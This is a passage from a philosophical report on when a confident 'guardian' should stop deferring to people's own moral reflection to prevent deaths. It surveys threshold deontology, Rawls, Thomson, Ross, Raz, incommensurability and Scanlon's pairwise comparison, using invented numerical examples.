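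Weak superiority can also be less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose that n conclusions with 46 hints are together worth 100 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), and n conclusions with 47 hints are together worth 99 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). A single conclusion is then worth 50 with 46 hints and 49.5 with 47. But seven conclusions with 46 hints are worth about 99.2, and no number of conclusions with 47 hints can be worth more than 99. In their earlier paper *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz concluded that breaks of this kind are unavoidable but less drastic than other philosophers had suggested.

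This saves the ranking from absurdity, but it creates a serious problem for anyone who wants the guardian to wait. The eighth person's conclusion adds only 0.4 to the total and the ten-millionth adds practically nothing, so it would hardly matter whether ten million people or only ten reached the conclusion themselves. Self-authorship would also have a limited total value, so enough deaths would outweigh it unless each additional death also counted for less than the one before. Smith objects to a similar way of ranking lives above headaches because it gives different people's wellbeing different value. Discounting deaths in this way would make later victims' lives count for less than earlier ones', which is no more acceptable.

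### A priority that can lapse

Rawls avoids some of these problems because his priority is conditional. It holds only in what he calls reasonably favourable conditions, in which a society could establish the basic liberties and let people exercise them fully if it had the political will. Whether a society meets these conditions depends on factors such as its culture, its skill in running institutions and its economic development, which doesn't have to be especially high. Rawls thought the United States met them.

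Rawls's priority could lapse in a catastrophe, for example if a famine left a country unable to hold elections or run courts. But the number of deaths matters only through its effect on institutions, and killing even a million animals a year may have no such effect. The priority is therefore still fanatical when the victims are animals in a stable democracy, because the guardian must respect the authors' vote whether the practice kills 1,000 of them a year or a billion.

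Absolute priority works much better if the victims are people. A guardian then has to reconcile the authors' political liberty with the victims' right not to be killed, and both are basic liberties. Rawls wants to protect what he calls the central range of each liberty. The authors keep most of their political liberty if a ban overrides one vote, but victims who are killed lose all of theirs. The guardian can therefore reasonably end the practice without deciding how many deaths per author would be acceptable.

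But in the waiting case the guardian is only 90% confident that the victims count, and Rawls's rule doesn't specify how much confidence is needed to treat them as holders of basic liberties. If any chance is enough, the guardian may have to override people's votes to protect beings that almost certainly don't count. If only certainty is enough, it will never protect anyone whose standing is in doubt. If the threshold is somewhere in between, it faces Huemer's problem when it has to judge several doubtful cases.

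A defender could instead extend the list of liberties to animals, or say that once enough victims die, conditions are no longer favourable and the priority lapses. Rawls resists a longer list because it risks bringing back the "indeterminate and unguided balancing problems" that the priority was meant to avoid. The second reply requires somebody to decide how many deaths are enough.

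## Deferring up to a threshold of harm

Threshold deontologists accept that they must decide how many deaths are enough to override a constraint. A guardian that followed their view would let people reflect until waiting would allow that many deaths.

As an example of such a limit, Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* describes the position that killing an innocent person is wrong unless it is the only way to prevent something as bad as the deaths of fifty others. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) reports that the legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. Moore compares a constraint to a dam, where the water can rise a long way without changing anything downstream but spills over once it reaches the top. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) quotes his opinion that real interrogators will almost never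 face consequences bad enough to justify torturing an innocent person.

A threshold view avoids both fanatical deference and complete disregard for autonomy, because the guardian would act to prevent a large enough number of deaths but not a single slight injury. It is harder to show that the choice of threshold isn't arbitrary.

### Thomson on rights and benefits

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson works out in detail when a benefit to some people can justify failing to respect another person's right. She calls a right that one person holds against another a *claim*, and says that anyone who fails to respect a claim *infringes* it, whether or not they are justified. She starts from what she calls the Tradeoff Idea, that infringing a claim is permissible if and only if doing so would be sufficiently better for the people it benefits than not doing so would be for the claim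 holder.

How much better it must be depends on how *stringent* the claim is. The worse it would be for the person who holds the claim to have it infringed, the more stringent the claim is. A person's claim against being kicked in the shin is weak if the kick would only leave a bruise, but very strong if they have a disease that would make it fatal.

Thomson goes on to call the Tradeoff Idea "grossly oversimple". One problem is that even a huge benefit doesn't justify infringing a claim if there is another way to get the same benefit. So if the guardian can save the victims by suspending the practice and leaving the debate alone, it may not manipulate people instead, even if a million lives are at stake.

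Another problem is how the benefits are distributed. Nobody may kill one person to spare billions of others a minor headache, however much relief that adds up to. Thomson's solution, the High-Threshold Thesis, requires at least one person to gain so much that her gain alone would justify the infringement. Since nobody may kill one person to save one other, the thesis implies that nobody may kill one to save a billion either. Thomson accepts this, but she knows that many people won't, and she doesn't rely on the thesis in her later arguments.

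If the victims count morally, the thesis rules out one defence of the practice. No author gains enough from reaching a moral conclusion herself to justify killing even one person, and under the thesis ten million such gains can't be added together. But the guardian, which isn't killing anyone, is asking whether it may infringe the authors' claims to save the victims. Saving one victim's life easily justifies taking away one author's say over one law. The thesis limits adding up benefits, but not adding up infringements. If ten million small infringements don't add up either, the guardian should act to save a single victim. If they do, the defence needs to explain why the authors' small losses add up when small gains don't.

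The philosopher Samantha Brennan gives numbers more weight. As Cook explains, she allows a right to be infringed only if each beneficiary has some minimum at stake, at least one has as much at stake as the person whose right is infringed, and the total at stake is large enough. Cook objects that this would forbid cutting off one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs. The waiting case meets Brennan's first two conditions because every victim has a life at stake, but the guardian still needs to know how large the total must be.

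### What would the guardian be doing wrong?

A threshold is relevant only if acting early would break a constraint, and stopping the killing may not break one. Thomson imagines a doorbell wired so that pressing it will kill a man, Nicholas. People are normally free to press their own doorbells, but Nicholas has a claim against the owner of this one that she not press it. In the same way, if the victims count morally, they have a claim against people who carry on the practice, however innocent it looks. A guardian that stops those people takes away nothing they were entitled to. Few deontologists think it is wrong to restrain an attacker, and doing so doesn't require a minimum number of victims.

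The guardian's method could still violate a constraint. If it faked a message from God to frighten people out of the practice, it would wrong them even if the victims counted morally. Overriding a fair vote might also violate a constraint, if a people is entitled to decide together whom its laws protect. And there is a 10% chance that the victims don't count, in which case the guardian would be forcing people to give up something harmless.

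Some philosophers would deal with this last possibility by allowing an action only if its probability of violating a constraint is below a set limit. Tarsney points out in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that such a limit seems arbitrary too, and it has the same problem with combined risks that Huemer found in absolute rankings.

Even if acting would break no constraint, the guardian may think it is permitted not to act. Thomson argues that people have no claim to be saved. In her example, a surgeon can save Alfred only by killing a healthy young man for his heart. If Alfred had a claim to be saved, it would be as stringent as the young man's claim not to be killed, because each would lose his life. The surgeon could then toss a coin to decide between them, which he obviously may not do. But Thomson also thinks it would be monstrous not to throw a life preserver to a drowning child.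 By the same standard, a guardian that could easily save the victims might be gravely at fault for waiting, even if it infringed nobody's claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes thresholds for permissions as well as for constraints. On this view, people may put their own concerns first until the harm they could prevent becomes too great. Governments may have less freedom. The legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina conclude in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010) that constraints bind public officials but that permissions to do less good don't apply to them. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, disagrees. In *Private and public morality*, a chapter of their book, Zamir and Medina also reject the idea that officials should look only at consequences while individuals obey constraints. If they are right, a government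 can justify waiting only by naming a constraint that forbids it to act, not by saying that the practice is none of its business.

The most plausible constraint is one against overriding a people's collective decision. If it exists, the guardian needs to know how many deaths would justify breaking it.

### Totals, ratios and functions

The simplest threshold is a fixed total, such as 2,000 deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a sliding scale, where the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. A sliding scale makes more sense for the guardian, because deceiving ten million people about morality is worse than overriding their vote and should have a higher threshold.

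A threshold can also be a ratio. If the guardian may accept one death for every 2,000 authors, its limit with ten million authors is 5,000 deaths. But a single ratio may not suit cases of every size. Wonnell imagines someone who thinks killing ten innocent people is permissible only if it saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to one. If an atomic bomb would kill ten million people and save the human race of seven billion, the ratio is only 700 to one, so the rule would forbid using the bomb, and everyone would die.

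Zamir and Medina propose mathematical threshold functions, which are more flexible. They want to combine the precision of cost-benefit analysis with moral constraints, and Zamir and Medina include autonomy among the values that come before good outcomes. To take a simple illustration that isn't from their book, the guardian's limit could be

T = K + r × A,

where A is the number of authors, r the deaths it may accept per author, and K a fixed amount it may accept however few authors there are. If K is 500 and r is one in 2,000, the limit for ten million authors is 5,500.

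Writing the limit as a function forces people to state their assumptions, but it doesn't determine what K and r should be. Wonnell doubts that moral judgements change smoothly enough for functions of this kind. He also warns that politicians could abuse the method, because they would have so much freedom to decide which actions break a constraint and when the constraint can be overridden. A ruler who wanted to ban something could choose a small K.

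### Ten decisions to wait

Suppose the limit is 2,000 expected deaths, and the guardian reviews the practice every January. Waiting another year means 900 expected deaths, which is under the limit, so the guardian waits. The figure is the same at every review. After ten reviews, the guardian has followed its rule every time but has accepted 9,000 expected deaths, four and a half times the limit.

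Whether the guardian acts depends on how often it reviews the practice, and it is hard to see why the victims' lives should depend on that. A guardian that reviewed the practice every two years would count 1,800 deaths, which is below the limit, and wait, while one that reviewed it every three years would count 2,700 and act.

The guardian could keep a running total of deaths instead. The total would be 1,800 after two years and 2,700 after a third, so the guardian would step in at the start of the third year. This is worse than acting at once, because 1,800 victims have died and people still lose the chance to reach the conclusion themselves.

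A better solution is to make one decision about the whole period, counting all the deaths that will happen before people reach the conclusion. The total is then 9,000, so the guardian acts today. Cook uses similar reasoning to answer one of Alexander's puzzles. Suppose the police may torture a terrorist's innocent mother only if this will save at least 100 hostages. They begin, and the terrorist gives up one hostage. Only 99 are now in danger, so the police apparently have to stop, having tortured her to save one person. Cook replies that saving all 100 justifies the torture "from start to finish", so the police should continue. If Cook is right, the guardian's waiting should also be judged as a whole.

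This works only if the guardian can predict how long it will have to wait. Suppose it waits because it expects people to need two more years, which means 1,800 deaths. Two years later they still aren't ready, and it makes the same forecast again. After five such forecasts it has accepted 9,000 expected deaths, even though it considered the whole remaining period each time. It would do better to treat the first failed forecast as evidence that people may need longer than it thinks. If it then expected a wait of four years, it would count 3,600 deaths and act.

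A threshold also requires a decision about which harms to count together. Ten unrelated practices, one after another, might each cause 900 expected deaths before people give them up. If each practice has its own limit of 2,000, the guardian never acts. If they share a limit, the guardian stops the third practice and protects its potential victims only because it let people die from the first two.

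### Why that number and not another?

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis (1992) argues that threshold deontologists can't justify any particular number. He imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone commits a murder. Act 1 is murdering one person to save one, Act 2 is murdering one to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which saves everyone on a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 isn't. According to Ellis, she then seems committed to four claims:

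1. At some number, the act stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. Nobody can specify that number without being arbitrary.
3. The number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary.

Ellis traces the problem of setting a threshold to the reasons on each side. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself and not because of its consequences, so we can't work out from its wrongness how bad the consequences of refraining would have to be to justify it. Some people reply that a wise person can judge each case without a formula. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric" unless there are considerations that can settle the matter.

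He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to get someone having a heart attack to hospital. People may disagree about how fast is too fast, but they know what kind of fact would settle the question, because speed limits exist to prevent death and injury and the driver is also trying to prevent a death.

Some of the reasons for deferring to people's own reflection are like the reasons for speed limits. One is that guardians make mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that guardians as confident as this one have been right only 60% of the time, and that a mistaken ban is as bad as 5,000 deaths. If L is the number of deaths that acting would prevent, the guardian should act only when

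0.6 × L > 0.4 × 5,000,

which means when L is above about 3,333. This is a principled threshold, because it follows from the reason for having one. But it comes entirely from comparing harms, and it would drop to zero for a guardian that was never wrong. If someone wants to raise it because self-authorship is valuable in itself, Ellis can ask her by how much.

Another of Alexander's objections concerns an extra victim who brings the number of people in danger up to the threshold. Suppose that 99 hostages are in danger and the police may torture only if at least 100 people are. The police lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb, so that he becomes the hundredth. They may then torture the terrorist's mother, and everyone survives. The man may even be better off, since the explosion might have injured him where he was before.

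The same could happen in a version of the waiting case where the victims are animals and waiting would mean 1,999 expected deaths. An activist secretly sends two more animals to the slaughterhouse. At 90% confidence, this adds 1.8 expected deaths and takes the total over the threshold of 2,000, so the guardian saves them all.

Cook answers that the police do wrong because they use the man as a means to make the torture permissible. That is a fair criticism of the police, and perhaps of the activist. But it doesn't explain why the guardian had to let all the other animals die until two more joined them.

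Alexander also complains that once the threshold is reached, the view treats people whose sacrifice would save others as expendable resources. This complaint is less serious in the waiting case, because the guardian doesn't kill or torture the people who are reaching their own moral conclusions. It is more serious on behalf of the victims, because with a fixed limit of 2,000 deaths, the guardian waits whether waiting will kill nobody or 1,999 people.

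### Can anyone defend the line?

A defender can reject Ellis's first claim by saying that the threshold is vague. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. Likewise, there may be no exact number of deaths at which the guardian should act, although one is clearly too few and a billion is clearly enough. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact figure, but two people who agree that the threshold is vague can still disagree about whether it is around 2,000 or around 200,000. If 9,000 deaths were expected, the first person would have the guardian act and the second would have it wait.

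Cook replaces the single point with a range. Using Ellis's example, he suggests that the murder might be forbidden if it saved fewer than 50 people, optional if it saved between 50 and 100, and required if it saved more. He would find the ends of the range by averaging people's considered judgements, which surveys could collect. He accepts that there is no principled way to weigh a constraint against consequences, but thinks the result isn't arbitrary, because threshold deontology is supposed to describe common sense.

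Alexander had said he would want a deeper explanation even if almost everyone agreed on the number 56. Cook answers that someone trying to systematise common sense doesn't owe one. That may be so, but the guardian's problem arises because common sense about the victims may be mistaken. Cook would also let each culture set its own thresholds, but the victims have no part in setting the average. If the guardian asked people how many of these deaths would justify overruling them, most would presumably say that no number would, since they don't think the victims count.

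In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) tries to show that thresholds fit within deontology by arguing that the more stringent duty takes priority on both sides of the threshold. Below it, the duty not to break the constraint is more stringent than the duty to prevent the harm, but above it the harm is so great that the duty to prevent it becomes more stringent. On this account, deontologists don't switch to another moral theory when things get bad enough. But as Moore says, stringency has to be explained in a way that doesn't beg the question. If the only evidence that a duty is more stringent is that it takes priority, the guardian can't use stringency to decide which duty should take priority.

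In *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, Johnson (2019) answers the charge that moderate deontology makes people expendable. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives away a million dollars and saves 10,000 lives. Janik can stop a bomb from killing 10,001 people only by killing an innocent bystander who has the detonator inside him. Each saves a net 10,000 lives. Claudia can simply be glad, but something would be wrong with Janik if he were. Johnson thinks he should feel *tragic-remorse*, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze for the remorse that suits someone who has had to do something terrible for good reason. This remorse is fitting, which shows that the constraint still applied to Janik even though he was right to infringe it.

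A guardian that ended the practice early could treat the people who made the law with the same kind of respect. It would owe them an honest explanation, perhaps an apology, and renewed control over the law as soon as possible. These obligations would distinguish it from a guardian that thought people's judgement had never mattered.

Johnson argues for a threshold because respecting people includes *acknowledging* them, which means giving their lives a real part in the decision. If no number of lives could change what Janik does, he isn't really taking the 10,001 into account. Likewise, a guardian that would wait however many people died can't claim to respect the victims. This is a good argument against fanatical deference, and it comes from the same respect for persons that makes deontologists want constraints.

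Her argument doesn't establish where the threshold is, which she leaves to other work. To explain why it should be high, she appeals to the common view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. This makes sense for Janik, who has to kill someone. It is much less helpful for the guardian, because the guardian would be stopping a killing.

### Ten authors or ten million

Anyone setting the limit must also decide whether it should depend on the number of authors. The dilemma that follows is this report's own analysis. The table shows how many deaths the guardian may accept under each kind of limit, using the same invented figures as before.

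| Authors | Fixed limit of 2,000 | One death per 2,000 authors | 500 deaths plus one per 2,000 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 | About 500 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 505 |
| 10 million | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

If the limit doesn't rise with the number of authors, ten people's reflection justifies as much harm as ten million's. The guardian could let 2,000 victims die so that ten people could work out for themselves that they should stop, which is 200 deaths for each of the ten. The mixed rule in the last column is only somewhat better, allowing about 50 deaths for each.

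If the limit rises with the number of authors, it sets an exchange rate between deaths and authors. The rate is constant if the limit is proportional to the number of authors, and falls as the group grows if the limit rises more slowly. Either way, Ellis's question becomes why the rate is one death per 2,000 authors and not one per 200. A similar worry applies to sliding scales in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong may always give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own actions.

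A deontologist might answer that she owes it to each person separately to respect the constraint, so the number of people doesn't matter. Another of Alexander's cases counts against this. The limit is again 100 lives, and the police torture the terrorist's brother and sister to save 100 hostages. Alexander assumes they act wrongly, because 100 lives justify torturing one person but not two. If it takes more to justify wronging two people than one, it should take more to justify wronging ten million than ten.

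A better defense of a fixed limit is that the voters make a single decision together. International law treats Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, and India, which has about 1.4 billion, as equally sovereign. If the guardian wrongs people only by overruling their collective vote, it commits one wrong however many of them voted, so a fixed limit is at least coherent. This defense doesn't work for moral understanding, which each person gains or loses individually. Even for votes, it is hard to accept in extreme cases. If ten settlers on a remote island vote to continue a practice that will kill 1,999 victims, few people would think their vote deserves as much deference as a nation's.

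### The precedent of non-intervention

States face a problem like the guardian's when a foreign government abuses its own people. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), Mill argued that outsiders generally shouldn't fight to free a people from its own rulers. He thought people who don't care enough about liberty to win it themselves won't keep it if somebody gives it to them, and that the struggle for liberty develops the character needed to keep it. He made an exception when a foreign power was helping the tyrant, since the people were then facing more than their own rulers.

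Mill, who had spent his career at the East India Company, also thought the rule didn't protect peoples he called barbarous, because he considered them unready to govern themselves. His exception shows why it is risky to let any guardian decide who is capable of reflection, since the guardian can then excuse itself from deferring to anyone it wants to rule.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer took up Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), but allowed intervention against acts that "shock the moral conscience of mankind", such as massacre and enslavement. He reasons that non-intervention is a way to respect a political community that is working out its own future. When a government massacres its own people, there may no longer be such a community to respect, and telling the victims to help themselves is useless.

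This limit is principled because it follows from the reason for deferring. But it specifies a kind of wrong without setting a numerical threshold, and it covers only some versions of the waiting case. If the victims are people whom the majority has enslaved, Walzer's reason for setting deference aside applies directly, however many people are reaching their own moral conclusions. If the victims are animals, his reason doesn't apply, because killing them leaves intact the political community of those reaching the conclusions.

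In 2001 the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which the Canadian government had set up, published *The Responsibility to Protect*. The report would allow military intervention in response to large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing that was happening or about to happen, but only as a last resort, with proportionate means and a reasonable chance of success. The commission declined to put a number on "large scale". It acknowledged that people might disagree about cases in which many small incidents build up into a large atrocity. The guardian has the same difficulty with its yearly reviews.

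The high threshold for military intervention is weak evidence of how much self-determination is worth, because it also reflects the harm that wars do. If an invasion to prevent 5,000 killings would itself kill 6,000 people, staying out doesn't show that a state thinks self-determination is worth 5,000 lives. Governments criticise each other, cut off aid and offer asylum in response to much smaller abuses. In the original waiting case, ending the practice kills nobody, so the harm of intervening is not a reason for a high threshold.

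## Weighing without a fixed priority

A guardian that adopted pluralist weighing would set no fixed limit and would weigh the authors' loss against the victims' deaths in each case. It is hard to explain how anyone can tell which matters more when the answer isn't obvious.

### Several duties and no formula

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gave a version of this view that philosophers still defend. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose, and on the way she could prevent a serious accident. Ross thinks she should break the promise. But if keeping it would do as much good as breaking it to help a stranger, he thinks she should keep it. A promise therefore counts for something apart from the good that keeping it does, but not enough to justify letting the accident happen.

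Ross calls keeping a promise a *prima facie duty*, meaning that a person ought to do it unless the act has some other feature that counts more strongly against it. His first list also includes making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude, acting justly, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring people. When two of these duties conflict, Ross says, a person should study the situation until they form "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one is more pressing.

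Ross expected the objection that this gives people no principle for deciding. He answered that philosophers who tell people to produce the most good have the same problem. When they have to choose between knowledge and pleasure, for instance, they can offer only an opinion about which is the greater good. He also saw no reason to assume that every duty is a duty for the same reason.

*An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, a defence of Ross, points out that he offers some general guidance. He thinks no duty always takes precedence, but some are weightier by nature, so a lighter duty needs more in its favour to override them. For example, the duty not to injure people is weightier than the duty to help them, which is why nobody should steal from one person to give to another.

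This ranking gives the guardian limited help. Ending the practice would help the victims, and waiting might help the people responsible for it become wiser and better. Ross counts both as ways of helping others, so the guardian has to compare different goods under a single duty, and Ross admits that people have only opinions to go on when they do that.

Ross's account of how duties combine is more useful. He bases the duty to obey the law on gratitude for what the state provides, an implicit promise to obey, and the good that laws do. Under a very bad government the laws do little good, so the duty is weaker. A duty to leave moral questions to other people might similarly rest on the good that reflection does them, the injury that coercion does them, and any promise the guardian has made. A guardian that swore to respect referendums would then have a stronger duty to wait than one that made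 no promise and can stop the practice without hurting anyone. This is a principled reason for the acceptable amount of harm to vary, but it doesn't determine how many deaths are acceptable.

### Raz's independence condition

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz stated the guardian's comparison almost exactly. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, asks when one person can have a duty to submit to another's will. His answer has two main conditions:

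1. *Normal justification*: she would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the authority than by not doing so.
2. *Independence*: on the matters in question, it is better for her to conform to those reasons than to decide for herself without the authority.

If the guardian's 90% confidence is reliable, the waiting case easily meets the first condition, because the authors are acting on a view that has only a 10% chance of being right and would do better to obey. Whether it also meets the independence condition depends on whether it matters more that they stop killing or that they decide for themselves.

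*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates the condition with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about inflatable toys loses little by leaving the decision to the board. But if deciding on a rule were an important exercise of a member's autonomy, the board might not meet the condition.

Raz's reason for including the condition suggests how much weight deciding for oneself should have. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that Raz thinks of autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world". They partly determine what is valuable for them by choosing their projects, relationships and causes. A young woman might therefore have good reason to choose her own career even if her parents would choose a better one, because her commitment to it is part of what makes it worthwhile.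 But choosing can't make it true that the victims don't count. Raz also held, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. His reasons for protecting people's choices therefore give little support to a choice to go on killing.

They leave more room for the value of understanding. Kirby describes Raz's distinction between *conforming* to a reason, which is doing what it supports, and *complying* with it, which also requires understanding the reason and acting because of it. Authors who obey a ban conform to the reason not to kill the victims, but they may not comply with it. If the guardian waits, it does so partly because it hopes they will come to comply.

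Raz adds that an authority's legitimacy must be something its subjects can know. Kirby finds support in Raz's work both for and against also requiring subjects to believe that the authority meets Raz's conditions. If they must, the guardian has no authority over authors who think it is wrong about the victims. But the guardian might still be right to stop them, since a passer-by doesn't need authority over an attacker to pull him off his victim.

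Raz doesn't give a method for comparing the importance of deciding for oneself with the importance of conforming to reason. He considers the objection that people can't compare the two, and replies that they aren't as unrelated as the objection assumes. But he concedes, in a passage Placani quotes, that the cases for each "may be incommensurate". If they are, it is undetermined whether someone is subject to the authority. Placani argues that people in this position can't know whether the independence condition is met, which is awkward for Raz because he requires legitimacy to be knowable.

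In *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, Gur (2024) considers whether Raz has answered Wolff, who thought that the duty to judge for oneself conflicts with any authority. Gur argues that even if Raz's answer succeeds, it doesn't completely remove the tension. It relies on a "balancing act" in which one aspect of people's autonomy gives way to another. A patient who trusts a surgeon, for example, uses her own judgement to choose the surgeon and then stops judging each step of the treatment for herself.

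The people reaching their own moral conclusions haven't chosen the guardian, so they don't have the kind of control a patient has. But if the victims are people, their autonomy matters too. The guardian can then compare losses of the same good, as with Rawls's basic liberties, and the victims' losses are plainly larger. If the victims are animals that can't shape their lives in this way, the guardian still has to compare autonomy with life.

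### A value with a ceiling

Weighing can pass the tests for fanatical deference and complete disregard of autonomy if self-authorship has a positive value with a ceiling, while the badness of harm has none. Suppose the guardian measures both sides in deaths. The badness of the harm, w(H), is simply H, and the value of A people reaching a conclusion themselves is

v(A) = B × A / (A + k).

B is the ceiling, which v(A) approaches as the number of authors grows, and k is the number of authors at which the value reaches half of B. The guardian waits when v(A) is greater than H. To use invented figures, let B be 11,000 and k one million. In the waiting case,

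v(10,000,000) = 11,000 × 10/11 = 10,000.

The guardian waits when it expects 9,000 deaths, but would act if it expected more than 10,000. It would also wait if the only harm were a slight injury, and act if the practice killed a million beings a year.

A constant rate of acceptable deaths per person also passes those tests, but it would justify any number of deaths if the population were large enough. Here, no population would justify more than 11,000 deaths. Ten people reaching their own conclusions would justify only about a tenth of a death, so a tiny group wouldn't get the same deference as a nation.

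The table shows what happens if the ceiling is half or twice as high. The last column gives the longest wait the guardian would accept at 900 expected deaths a year.

| Ceiling (B) | Switching point for ten million authors | Verdict at 9,000 expected deaths | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 5,000 | Act | 5.6 years |
| 11,000 | 10,000 | Wait | 11.1 years |
| 22,000 | 20,000 | Wait | 22.2 years |

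The switching point is proportional to the ceiling. In the waiting case, the verdict changes at a ceiling of 9,900, so someone who chose 9,800 would act and someone who chose 10,000 would wait. The formula has the right general form, but it is useful only if there is a reason to choose one ceiling over another.

### What could fix the ceiling?

A ceiling makes most sense for a shared vote, because the value of one collective decision needn't grow without limit as more people take part. It also makes sense for catching mistakes, because the thousandth person to examine an argument will rarely find an error everyone else missed. But the guardian already counts mistakes about the victims as harm.

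A ceiling on moral understanding is much harder to justify. In the example, the first person's own conclusion is worth about 121 times as much as the ten-millionth person's. But a person doesn't understand less, or benefit less from understanding, because millions of others understand too.

A ceiling can also make the verdict depend on national borders. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have ten million people who would reach their own conclusions, and a practice that will cause 9,000 expected deaths in each country. If the ceiling B is 11,000 deaths, a guardian who considers each country separately waits in both and accepts 18,000 expected deaths in total. If the countries unite, the value of all twenty million people's conclusions is only about 10,476 deaths, so the guardian acts. Unification might matter if people were going to vote together, but it doesn't change what each of them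 would have understood.

Another way to look for a limit is to start with one person's life. Suppose an author faces 1,000 important moral questions, and thinking about such questions for herself accounts for at most a tenth of the value of her life. Each question then accounts, on average, for at most a ten-thousandth of that value. Across ten million authors, that adds up to at most 1,000 lives per question, so the guardian should act. But if each author faces only 100 important questions, the limit is 10,000 lives and the guardian may wait.

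This calculation is better than simply choosing B, because people can argue about how many moral questions a life contains and how much it matters to think them through. But "a tenth" is a guess, and the verdict depends on it. The calculation also assumes that someone can measure a part of one person's life against the whole of another's.

### When neither option is better

Perhaps no exact ceiling exists because self-authorship and lives have no common measure. The *small-improvement argument*, which Raz and the philosopher Ruth Chang both use, supports this idea. In the waiting case, it runs as follows:

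1. Waiting isn't better than acting, and acting isn't better than waiting.
2. Waiting with 8,999 expected deaths is better than waiting with 9,000.
3. Waiting with 8,999 expected deaths still isn't better than acting.
4. If waiting with 9,000 and acting were equally good, anything better than the first would also be better than the second.
5. So waiting with 9,000 and acting aren't equally good either.

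If this is right, neither option is better, but they aren't equally good. Someone who thinks 9,000 deaths are obviously too many will reject the first step, but she could run the argument again with a smaller number that she finds hard to judge.

Raz concludes that such options are *incommensurable*, meaning that people can't compare them. Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that they can be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls *parity*. She considers whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless painter she names Talentlessi. A series of imaginary painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang doubts that one small improvement could turn a painter who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. So Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart, even if neither was more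 creative and they weren't equally creative.

Similarly, if waiting means a billion deaths, it is clearly worse than acting. If we lower that number one death at a time, it is hard to see how a single death could make the two options incomparable. Critics object that this kind of reasoning also seems to prove that a man never goes bald, since losing one hair never makes the difference. Chang has replies, but the objection is a good reason not to rely on the argument alone.

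In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), John Broome instead thinks "better than" is vague in hard cases, just as "bald" is vague for some men. It is then neither true nor false that waiting is better, so the first step of the small-improvement argument isn't true. Reducing one option's deaths by one may still leave the comparison vague. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for a separate kind of incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle about vague comparisons that Erik Carlson rejects.

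### A range of answers or none

Whether the two options are on a par or the comparison is vague matters less to the guardian than whether deaths and self-authorship can be compared at all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that waiting is clearly better below 2,000 expected deaths and acting is clearly better above 50,000. In between, neither is clearly better, so the guardian may do either, but it still has to act to prevent a million deaths. If deaths and self-authorship were completely incomparable, acting would be no better than waiting even if waiting meant a billion deaths. The guardian could then wait through any catastrophe without making a mistake, so that view would fail the test for fanatical deference.

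Even with a range, the guardian isn't free to decide each case as it likes. Suppose it faces two practices with ten million authors each. Ending the first would prevent 40,000 expected deaths and ending the second would prevent 3,000, and both numbers are within the range. If the guardian waits in the first case and acts in the second, it accepts 40,000 deaths to preserve one group's chance to reflect. If it did the reverse, it would preserve an equally large group's chance and accept only 3,000 deaths. The first pair of choices is clearly worse, although each choice was permissible by itself.

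To avoid such results in cases that differ only in the number of deaths, the guardian has to choose a limit within the range and keep to it. For ten million authors, the range runs from one death per 5,000 authors to one per 200. Parity or vagueness may explain why no single limit is the right one, but the guardian still has to pick one. It might let the authors pick, out of respect for their judgement, but they would presumably choose the highest limit in the range.

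### One author against one victim

The calculations so far have added up losses across people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that this is often a mistake. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. He is receiving extremely painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and the viewers' complaints don't combine into a stronger one.

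This is *pairwise comparison*. The guardian compares the strongest complaint that any one person could make against each option. If it waits, a victim can complain that she will lose her life. If it acts, an author can complain that she will lose the chance to reach one moral conclusion herself. The victim's complaint is far stronger, so the guardian should act even if there is only one victim and there are a billion authors. (Scanlon's theory mainly concerns beings who can assess reasons, but he considers letting a trustee object on behalf of an animal.)

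Pairwise comparison also respects autonomy when the harm is small enough. If the worst result of waiting would be one grazed knee, someone denied the chance to reach a moral conclusion themselves could have the stronger complaint, and the guardian should wait. The method only requires ranking individual losses, so it doesn't require deciding how many people's chances to reach their own conclusions would outweigh a given number of deaths.

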